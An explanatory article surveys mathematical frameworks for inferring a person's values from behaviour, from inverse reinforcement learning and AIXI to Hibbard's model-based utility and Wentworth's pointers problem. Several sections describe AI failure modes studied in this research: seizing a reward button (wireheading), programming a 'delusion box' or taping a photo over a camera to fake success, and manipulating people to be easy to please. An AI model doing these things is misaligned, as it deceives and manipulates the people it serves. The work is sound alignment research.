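# Estimating a human's values from behaviour: mathematical frameworks for general agents

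## The problem and its basic terms

Estimating a human's values from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do, and expressing it in a mathematical form that a machine can act on. The problem belongs to artificial intelligence, especially research on keeping powerful systems in line with human aims. The evidence is a record of the person's choices and the circumstances in which they made them. The result, called a value estimate, describes the person's utility function, which assigns a number to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for those that are better for that person. An estimate may be a single utility function, a probability distribution over many, or the set of all functions consistent with the record. Some methods work only for a single narrow task, such as moving a robot arm. General frameworks try to avoid assuming a fixed task, a small set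 of situations or a perfectly rational human, which makes the mathematics harder.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers it very difficult to code values directly into an artificial agent, and sees a standing risk that an error will do serious harm. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, argues that values are too complex for anyone to formalise by hand and proposes estimating them from behaviour (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in a reference work, describes a similar difficulty in more modest engineering, where engineers spend much of their effort adjusting a numerical goal until the best behaviour under that goal is the task they had in mind. Its example is driving. A competent driver weighs speed against safety, comfort and the law, but would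 struggle to say how much weight each one gets.

A machine that copies a person's behaviour without estimating her values can fail when circumstances change. A list of the turns a commuter takes is of little use when a road closes, but someone who knows the commuter's destination and how much she minds being late can find another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related reason for estimating values, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000: a goal often takes much less space to state than the behaviour that serves it.

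De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their behaviour ever reveals. A man may care a great deal about what happens to his village after his death, for example, but never face a choice that shows it. An AI must therefore predict the rest of his values from a small sample, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. Another problem is what "values" means. In *Literature Review*, a survey of what 22 writers on AI safety had proposed up to early 2019, Turchin and Denkenberger object that Sezener equates values with a function behind behaviour, and so overlooks unconscious behaviour and inner contradictions. The objection is fair, because a utility function is a model of what someone values, and it may not fit a person with conflicting values at all.

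### The two-box example

In a small example that illustrates the terms, a person sits in front of two boxes, one on the left and one on the right. One box holds an apple and the other a biscuit. The person chooses a box and keeps what is in it, then someone refills the boxes. The person makes three choices in all while an AI watches. Before each choice, both the person and the AI can see which box holds what.

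The case has two versions. In the fixed version, the apple is on the left in all three rounds. In the swapped version, it is on the left in the first two rounds and on the right in the third. The person takes the apple in every round of both versions.

The AI considers three candidates for the person's utility function:

| Candidate | What it counts | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| U1, "apple" | rounds in which the person gets the apple | 2 bits |
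| U2, "biscuit" | rounds in which the person gets the biscuit | 2 bits |
| U3, "left box" | rounds in which the person chooses the left box | 3 bits |

The AI must judge from the three choices which candidate is the person's own. The last column relies on description length, which is explained later.

### Acting in an environment

The standard model of behaviour in this literature is a loop, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out in its most general form. At each time step t, an agent takes an action aₜ and the environment then returns an observation oₜ. The history hₜ is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. If the person is the agent and the food in the chosen box is the observation, the complete history of the swapped version is left, apple, left, apple, right, apple.

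A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. For example, "take the apple wherever it is", "always choose the left box" and "toss a coin" are all policies. The environment has a rule of the same form, μ(o | h, a), which gives the probability of each observation o after a history h and an action a. Hutter notes this symmetry between agent and environment, then breaks it by having the environment send the agent a reward with each observation. He reasons that humans will eventually be the environment a machine deals with, and that humans want to dictate what counts as good. In value inference, the human is instead the agent being studied, and the machine never sees the rewards.

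Reward and utility differ in what they grade. A reward function R grades a single step, and the reward at step t is rₜ. A utility function U grades the whole history. The usual link between them is a discounted sum,

U(h) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With only three rounds there is no need to discount, so U1 is a plain sum with one point for each apple.

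Not every utility function can be split into a sum of scores for each round. If the person wants to have tasted both foods by the end, no fixed scores for an apple and a biscuit in each round can represent that preference, because the value of the third choice depends on the first two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore let utility depend directly on the history. This wider class includes utility functions for which no policy is best. In one of their examples, an agent receives a single payoff of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting eventually is better than never acting, but waiting one more step always increases the payoff. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility.

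Much of the literature works with a simpler environment, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. It is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) therefore needs only the present state as input. In the boxes example, the state could be the round number and the apple's location. In Hutter's general model, the only state is the complete history. Because a complete history never repeats, an observer cannot learn how a person behaves after a given history by counting their actions over many occurrences of it.

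### Weighing the candidates

Bayes' rule turns observed behaviour into a judgement about the candidates:

P(U | h) = P(h | U) · P(U) / P(h).

P(U) is the prior, the probability that the AI gives to a utility function before it sees the history h. P(h | U) is the likelihood, the probability of that history if the person had that utility function. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(h), which makes the probabilities of all candidates sum to one, gives the posterior P(U | h). *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the rule in this form to infer the reward functions of people who attack computer systems, and keeps only the function with the highest posterior. The likelihood requires an assumption about how people with given values choose, mistakes included, and the prior requires one about which utility functions are probable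 to begin with.

Bayes' rule itself is silent on the prior. Hutter argues that only Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is general enough to supply one in every situation, and he measures simplicity by description length. Take a universal computer M, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x, coded as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that makes M print x:

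K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : M(p) = x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a million ones has a short program. A million random bits have, in all likelihood, no program much shorter than the string itself. A simplicity prior gives an object a weight such as 2^(−K(x)), so that every extra bit halves the weight.

This measure has two weaknesses. First, no algorithm computes K, because a search can find shorter and shorter programs but cannot, in general, establish that none shorter exists. Second, K depends on the choice of M, though only up to a constant. The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it could be much larger than the length of a two- or three-bit hypothesis, so the lengths in the two-box example are stipulated and don't describe any particular computer.

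The Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, counts all the programs for a string where K counts only the shortest. Feed M a program made of coin flips. The prior ξ(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability rule μ generates the data, the expected squared errors of ξ's predictions, summed over all time, stay below a bound proportional to K(μ), up to a constant. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. Accurate prediction is not enough to infer values, however, because two quite different sets of values can predict the same behaviour.

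### AIXI

Hutter joined this prior to the agent loop, and AIXI, the resulting agent, is the model from which several general frameworks for value inference start. AIXI does not know its environment. At each step it considers every program q that could be the environment, discards those that would have produced other observations or rewards than the ones received, and gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). It then follows the policy π with the largest weighted total

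Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q),

where V(π, q) is the reward that π would collect from q up to some horizon. After the next observation the whole calculation starts again.

Hutter called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but later work makes a weaker claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by this prior. It does not collect the highest reward in every environment. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, due to Jan Leike and Hutter, under which the agent is almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward for ever, and so has no incentive to test whether this is true.

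AIXI is also incomputable. Hutter's restricted version, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, needs computing time of the order t · 2^l, and 2^l already exceeds 10³⁰ when l is 100. AIXI is useful as a definition of ideal behaviour for an agent that receives rewards and must discover its environment. With that definition, we can state the opposite problem, in which we observe the behaviour but do not know the rewards.

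### Inverse reinforcement learning and the origins of the general problem

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In the usual form of IRL, the observer has a Markov decision process without its reward function R, plus a set of trajectories, which are sequences (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), … of states and actions, and looks for a reward function that explains them. Most IRL methods make further assumptions, which Sezener lists in a passage quoted by Turchin and Denkenberger: the agent fully observes its environment, the environment's rules and the reward function do not change, the Markov property holds, and the policy is fixed and optimal or close to it. He accepts these assumptions for motor tasks such as grasping but finds them unrealistic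 for high-level human values.

*Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, traces IRL to a 1998 paper by Russell. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. They also noted that many reward functions fit the same policy. They wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Concern for the safety of very capable machines came later, with Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to a summary on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI safety, Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise rewards can drift away from what its makers value. He proposed an agent comparable to AIXI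 that holds a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the history. Sezener (2015) combined the two lines of work, keeping the history-based setting and the simplicity prior while looking for the simplest pair of programs, one for the person's reward function and one for the person as an agent, that accounts for the observed actions.

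## How a human and an AI are placed in one environment

Sezener's search for a pair of programs needs a record of what the person did and saw. An AI starts with only its own history, in which the person appears as a shape on a camera or a voice on a microphone. How the AI gets from its own history to the person's depends on where the framework places the two of them. The human may be an unmarked part of the AI's environment, a second agent with separate actions and observations, or a computation that somebody has to find inside the AI's learned model of the world.

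### The human inside the AI's environment

AIXI is the only agent in its own model, and everything else, including people, is part of the environment. If AIXI watched the two-box example through a camera, a program that predicted the images well would have to contain something that reproduces the person's behaviour of reaching for the apple. But no part of the program has to be labelled "person", and nothing in the images separates what the person does (reach left) from what the box does (yield an apple).

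Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the human as part of the AI's environment and tries to identify the human within it. The problem is circular, because learning what people value takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI that hasn't yet learned this is dangerous. Hibbard therefore splits the AI into a first-stage agent that only learns a model of the world and a second-stage agent that later uses that model to act.

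The first-stage agent receives a long history hₘ, which ends at time m, and picks the single program that best explains it:

qₘ = the program q with the largest P(hₘ | q) · 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Hibbard selects a single program, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits, and he admits only programs with a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers. This makes the search finite. Hibbard explains why in an earlier version of the proposal, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. A program that merely lists the recorded observations reproduces them with certainty, so no program longer than that list can be selected.

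An accurate model has to cover how the world responds to actions, but the first-stage agent must not act. Hibbard therefore uses many surrogate agents to supply the actions in hₘ. Each surrogate talks to only one person, so none of them builds a model of society that it could use to manipulate people.

The second-stage agent then has to extract values from qₘ. Its designers give it a list of the people who exist at time m. As qₘ runs, it passes through internal states, and a state history z′ is one possible course of those states into the future. To find out how good z′ is for a person d, the AI extends z′ with a question to the simulated d, who must rate their recent experience between 0 and 1. The program is partly random, so the simulated person may answer in several ways. If z″ is a continuation in which d gives the answer w(z″), the estimate is the average answer weighted by probability:

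u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′).

If the simulated person would answer 0.2 three times in four and 0.6 otherwise, the estimate is 0.3.

Hibbard points out that an AI that maximised this number could succeed by altering people until they were easy to please. He therefore has the person as they were at time m judge the future. Two copies of qₘ run side by side, one at a state history zₘ that ends at time m and the other at the end of z′. The AI passes sights and sounds from the future copy to the simulated person in the present copy, who steers the view to look around and then gives a number. The record hₘ doesn't determine the program's internal state at time m, so Hibbard also averages over the candidates zₘ, weighting each by P(zₘ | hₘ, qₘ). He then transforms the scores to give extra weight to gains for people with low scores, and averages over everyone on the list and over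 the state histories that fit a given sequence of actions and observations. The result is a model-based utility function, which assigns values to states of a learned model instead of raw observations.

The AI reaches the simulated d through the same channel that d's surrogate used. This channel also identifies which part of the model is d, so nobody has to understand the inner workings of qₘ. The method still depends on strong assumptions. The program must predict how people would answer questions about worlds that no one has ever seen, and everyone on the list must have talked to a surrogate for long enough, which Hibbard admits is very intrusive. He also concedes that no computer in this universe could evaluate the equations exactly, so a real system would have to rely on samples.

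The AI learns its model from behaviour, but the value estimate is an answer to a question, and Hibbard gives a reason to distrust such answers. He describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard defends his procedure by arguing that it asks people to judge individual histories, which is easier than writing down their values, and that averaging over many people filters out inconsistencies. Rating a visible outcome is probably easier than explaining a preference, but averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone misjudges what life would be like in unfamiliar circumstances, that error stays in the estimate.

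### Two agents with separate histories

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give every agent its own actions and observations from the start. Their definition covers any number of agents, but a human H and an AI A are enough here. At step k the human takes the action aₖᴴ and the AI takes the action aₖᴬ at the same time. The environment μ then returns oₖᴴ to the human and oₖᴬ to the AI. Each of them sees only their own actions and observations, so the human's policy π_H depends on the human's history hᴴ and the AI's policy π_A on the AI's history hᴬ. The environment may depend on the joint history h, which contains both. The probability of a joint history of t steps is the product, over k = 1, …, t, of

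π_H(aₖᴴ | hₖ₋₁ᴴ) · π_A(aₖᴬ | hₖ₋₁ᴬ) · μ(oₖᴴ, oₖᴬ | hₖ₋₁, aₖᴴ, aₖᴬ).

The two policies' probabilities multiply because neither agent sees the other's current choice before choosing. Suppose that in the two-box example the person takes the apple with probability 0.9 in every round, the AI can only watch, and each box always yields what it holds. Each round then contributes a factor of 0.9 · 1 · 1, and the history with three apples has probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

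From the joint formula one can work out what the AI alone faces. Its subjective environment μ_A gives the probability of its next observation after its own history and action, and it comes from summing over everything on the human's side that the AI doesn't see:

μ_A(oₜᴬ | hₜ₋₁ᴬ, aₜᴬ) = Σ P(hₜ₋₁ᴴ | hₜ₋₁ᴬ) · π_H(aₜᴴ | hₜ₋₁ᴴ) · μ(oₜᴬ | hₜ₋₁, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ),

where the sum runs over the human's possible histories and next actions. The human's policy is a factor in the AI's environment. Exchange the letters, and the human's environment contains the AI in the same way. The AI's own policy drops out of μ_A, because its factors cancel once the AI's history is given.

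An AI that only predicts does not need to split μ_A into parts. To estimate values, it must separate π_H from μ, and the construction makes this possible by specifying which signals are the human's actions and which are the human's observations. The AI needs both kinds of signal. Suppose it sees which box the person opens but never what is inside, and the apple is equally likely to be in the left or right box each round. Someone who takes the apple nine times in ten then opens the left box with probability ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5. So does someone who takes the biscuit nine times in ten, which means the AI could never learn which of the two it was watching. Assistance games, in which the human and the AI share a reward function that only the human knows, use the same two-agent layout.

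### The grain-of-truth problem

An AI that learns by Bayes' rule cannot learn the human's policy if its prior gives that policy probability zero, because the probability then stays at zero whatever the human does. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about infinitely repeated games in which each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. If the players also respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own policy.

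It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the class consists of policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about which of these the opponent follows is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environment it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it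 considers. It therefore has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI. Letting the agents run each other's programs doesn't help, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, without end.

Leike and colleagues avoid the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. A program can query whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if that program also queries the oracle. This could lead to a paradox if a program queried whether it was more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the less likely value according to the oracle. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random, with equal probability for each answer. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the definition allows either answer in that case.

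Programs with access to the oracle can compute every ordinary computable policy and also optimal policies for Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the corresponding class of environments. Such an agent's hypotheses can include another agent as powerful as itself. The oracle isn't computable, but one version is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce provisional answers that get ever closer to the right ones, though nobody can tell when they are close enough.

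A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play when the agents must also learn what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give the players dogmatic priors, which make any departure from a fixed policy look disastrous. One player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the other always shows heads, so the player who wins on a match wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other, but their priors deter them from trying. Thompson sampling fixes this by having the agent draw one environment at random from its posterior, act optimally for that environment for a while, and draw again. The randomness makes it explore enough for play to approach an equilibrium.

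Two of the three researchers returned to the problem in Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. According to this paper, the 2016 work focused on Thompson sampling and neither correctly stated nor proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns plain Bayesian players in a known game. The new paper explicitly constructs the class of policies and a mixture within it that gives some weight to every member. If players use this mixture as their belief about one another, they come close to equilibrium without having to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper required.

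The construction also has to be consistent with older impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved one showing that a class of policies cannot meet four attractive conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues' class fails the purity condition, which requires every randomising policy to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions with more than some minimum probability under the randomising policy.

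It is doubtful that any of this describes people, because every player has to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that a common culture might play a similar role. Estimating a human's values may not always require an oracle, however. If a computer could in principle reproduce the person's policy, and the surroundings are computable too, then the AI's subjective environment is computable and AIXI's hypothesis class already includes it. The difficulty returns when a framework idealises the human as a perfect Bayesian who is also modelling the AI. The convergence theorems, like Solomonoff's, concern prediction, and predicting a person's behaviour is not enough to infer their values.

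### The human as a computation in a learned model

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, assumes an AI that plans with a large learned model of the world, trained only to predict observations. The model represents the human, called the operator, somewhere within it because its predictions would be less accurate otherwise, but no one has specified what counts as the operator's action. A component called the Agentometer, using a program that recognises the operator, returns a probability distribution over the policies the operator might be running. A second component, the Utiliscope, turns this into a distribution over utility functions.

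The evidence therefore includes more than a record of the operator's choices, because whatever the model has learned about other people, psychology or neuroscience also bears on what the operator would do in situations that never arise. But predicting the operator's behaviour is not enough for the Utiliscope, which scores a utility function partly by whether the operator's policy serves it better than randomly drawn policies would, an idea adapted from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal. To make the comparison, the AI must replace the operator's policy in the model with another and run the model forward. This is trivial in the two-agent formula, where π_H can be replaced without changing μ, but in a neural network the same numbers may encode both the operator and the operator's surroundings. According to the proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify the computations running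 in such a network.

The bridge transform, from Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, offers a way in theory to tell whether a computation ran. Roughly, a computation counts as having run if a different output from it would be inconsistent with the agent's beliefs about the physical world. For example, a pocket calculator that displays 391 because it worked out 17 × 23 would have displayed something else if the product were different, so the multiplication ran there. A stone would look the same whatever the product was, so the multiplication didn't run in the stone. The transform requires a joint belief about computations and physics, and how to obtain one from a neural network remains an open problem.

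A working detector would also find too many agents. Chess programs, evolution and even thermostats might score as more capable than the operator or have simpler goals, so the recognition program would have to be very reliable. PreDCA reduces the number of candidates by considering only agents that are causally responsible for the AI's existence. A reader's comment under *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests checking which bundle of preferences becomes active in the model when the AI talks to the operator or watches footage of them. This resembles Hibbard's use of the conversation channel and may well be the more practical approach, provided the AI keeps representing the operator in a form the detector can recognise as an agent.

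The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its developers implemented a small example with short lists of utility functions, policies and environments, but the agent's boundary was predefined. The example therefore tested the scoring but not the search for the human, which one of the developers later called the key difficulty. They expect to avoid the grain-of-truth problem because they don't model the operator as optimal.

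### The boundary between agent and world

Most of this mathematics assumes that the boundary between agent and environment is given in advance. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Its policy stays the same whatever happens in the environment, as if it were playing a video game from outside the screen. Hibbard points out, however, that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and that it can spy on them, manipulate them and damage them.

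For estimating values, the boundary around the human matters at least as much as the one around the AI. In the joint-history formula, a person's behaviour depends only on their own history of actions and observations. Lack of sleep, a drug or a brain injury changes behaviour without being something the person perceives. The formula still holds if a modeller calls the drug an observation, but π_H then describes how a body reacts to everything that happens to it. It no longer describes how a person chooses given what they know, which is the part that carries information about their values.

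Most attempts to remove the boundary have focused on the AI's side. The most direct is joint AIXI, which applies a universal prior to actions and observations together, as if one process had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter prove that its predictions can fail even in a trivially simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Their proof uses a sequence of actions chosen to make the predictions fail, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes the failure in deterministic environments.

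*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considers an agent with limited computing resources. The agent cannot compute what it would do with a bigger computer, so it learns from its own record how value has depended on resources, much as one can predict a chess program's rating from its search depth.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent forms beliefs about whole universes that contain it. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it treats its choices as evidence about agents that resemble it. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. An AI of this kind could use its model of itself to predict a human, which helps to the extent that the two make decisions in similar ways. Before any evidence comes in, the simplicity prior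 favours similar agents, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. The AI might therefore attribute its own values to the human at first and need a lot of evidence to correct this.

In the most extreme of these models, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. If a human were modelled this way, there would also be no boundary between the person and the environment, so no event would count as the person's action and there would be no behaviour from which to infer values.

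## What the values are defined over

After separating the person from the environment, a framework must still specify the inputs to the person's utility function. In the two-box example, U1 counts the rounds in which the person "gets the apple". Suppose one of the apples is a perfect wax copy, and the person puts it in a bag and never finds out. Whether U1 counts that round depends on its domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to.

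| Domain | Does the wax apple count? |
|---|---|
| Reward signals | Yes, if it produces the same signal as a real one |
| Histories of actions and observations | Yes, because the person observes the same things |
| States of a modelled world | No, provided the model distinguishes wax from fruit |
| The person's own concepts | It depends on what the person means by "apple" |

The choice of domain has to come before any estimation. If every candidate is a function of observations, no behaviour could lead the AI to conclude that the person wants real fruit. The domain must also suit both the person and the AI, because the function has to explain choices the person makes with their own senses and beliefs, and then guide an AI with different sensors and a different model of the world.

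### Dewey's value learner

AIXI values reward signals. Someone who wanted it to fetch apples could press a reward button after each delivery, but AIXI would then aim for button presses, which it could get just as well by seizing the button as by fetching apples. Researchers call this wireheading. In Dewey's alternative, the value learner, the AI is unsure about the utility function.

Suppose first that the AI knows the utility function U. Let h be the history so far, and let h′ be a complete history, up to some final step, that could follow if the AI now takes action a. The best action is the one with the largest

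Σ P(h′ | h, a) · U(h′),

summed over the possible histories h′. If the AI doesn't know U, it needs a pool of candidates and a rule P(U | h′) that gives the probability of each candidate after the history h′. Bayes' rule can supply these probabilities. The AI then replaces U(h′) with an average over the pool, and chooses the action with the largest

Σ P(h′ | h, a) · [ Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′) ],

where the inner sum runs over the candidates U.

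The inner probabilities depend on the future history h′, by which point the AI may know more than it does now. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online commentary on Dewey's paper, shows why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 1, and checking where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone used its present probabilities throughout, either destination would score 0.5 without checking and 0.4 with checking, so it wouldn't check. If it uses the probabilities it will have after checking, the plan to check first scores 0.9, so it checks.

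Maximising reward is the special case in which the pool contains only one function, the sum of the rewards. Any history with high rewards is then good, however the rewards came about. For a value learner, a press of the reward button is evidence about what the person wants, and the rule P(U | h′) can be chosen so that a press by the AI itself carries no weight.

The approach therefore depends entirely on that rule. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, the expression in square brackets is a single number for each h′, so the pool and the rule together amount to one fixed utility function over histories. If the rule takes whatever people tell the AI at face value, the AI could still gain by manipulating them. The commentary also finds that value learners handle approximation badly. An agent that can only look N steps ahead has a reason to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the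 next step, then N − 2, because otherwise its later self will spend effort on a period that the agent doesn't care about now.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Dewey's construction reduces to a utility function over histories. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent like AIXI has an optimal policy for every such function that is continuous and non-negative. A function that depends only on the history up to a fixed final step is continuous, so the theorem covers a value learner with a finite horizon.

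The main difficulty is with histories that break off. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that print a few observations and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore sum to less than one. On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, so the utility function must give values to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter propose instead that it represents ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming that the missing probability falls on the worst possible continuations.

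The two readings can rank policies differently. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the ending is read as death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3 and always choosing the safe one has a value of 1. The other reading assumes the worst continuation after the ending. If the lowest possible reward is 1, that continuation still gives 1 at every missing step, which raises the risky policy's value to 4/3. The two readings give the same values if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does. In that case the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value.

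The choice of reading also affects computability. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards it, even if nobody can tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function and the environment are both lower semicomputable, so is the best value any policy can achieve under the Choquet integral. This can fail under the death reading if rewards can be negative, because further computation may raise the estimated probability that the agent survives to receive negative rewards, which lowers the estimated value. Even under the Choquet integral, the agent isn't computable, because choosing an action would require comparing values whose estimates are all still rising, and the action with the lower estimate may turn out to have the higher value.

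Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death, and they concede that treating it as ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their theorems show what an agent could do with a utility function over histories, but don't establish whether any such function captures what a person wants.

### Self-delusion and model-based utility

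An agent that values its observations may find it easier to falsify them than to change the world. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and its surroundings. The box applies a program to whatever the surroundings send and passes the result to the agent. The initial program changes nothing, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box as well as an ordinary action.

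A reward-maximising agent will program the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The first number exceeds the second once

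p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent turns to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

An agent given a goal instead of rewards has the same problem if it judges the goal by its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that a goal-seeking agent will have the box display the observations that count as success whenever this is quicker than succeeding. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results and give proofs only where possible. The goal-seeking case is the most relevant to value learning, because even a correct estimate of someone's goal would fail if it took the AI's camera images as its input.

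Hibbard's model-based utility functions are a reply to this problem. Suppose an AI is supposed to put an apple on a table, and that fetching one works with probability 0.8. It could also tape a photograph of an apple over its camera, which works every time. If utility depends on the image, the photograph scores 1 and fetching scores 0.8. A model-based function instead works out how probable each state z of the learned model q is after the history h′, and averages the utilities of those states:

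U(h′) = Σ P(z | h′, q) · u(z).

The model includes the photograph and the table as well as the camera, and it predicts that taping up the photograph will leave the table empty, so taping it up scores 0. The function still takes a history as its input, but it uses the observations only as evidence about the world.

All of this requires an accurate model, as Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He answers that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a good answer for errors that lead to wrong predictions, but a model could predict every observation correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about.

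### The pointers problem

John Wentworth develops this difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. He models the human as an ideal Bayesian agent whose picture of the world consists mostly of latent variables, quantities that the agent infers and never observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent in this sense, since the eye only receives light. The human chooses the action a with the largest

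E_H[ u(X) | a ],

where X stands for the latent variables and E_H is the average according to the human's own beliefs. The AI has a different model, with variables Y. The pointers problem is to find which functions of Y, if any, correspond to X, and to say what "correspond" means.

People want u(X) itself to be high, but they can only estimate it. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some worlds contain a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures seldom show it. The person gives a lower rank to the few worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that killings should stay out of the news. Hibbard's procedure, in which a simulated person looks around a future and rates it, has the same weakness,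 because the rating can only reflect what the simulated person notices.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't help much, because they can't foresee all the consequences and may lack the concepts to describe them. A premodern thinker, for instance, might have had no concept of genetic engineering. Observing what people do is also limited. If utility is a sum of many terms and a choice affects only one of them, the person can choose well without considering the others, so we learn nothing about the others from that choice. This is one source of the value generalization problem that de Font-Reaulx describes.

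If the AI adopts the human's model, it also adopts the human's factual errors, but if it uses its own model, the inputs to u may not exist there. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, although ghosts don't exist. He is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because trees share features that help predict what the next tree will be like, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably notice the pattern.

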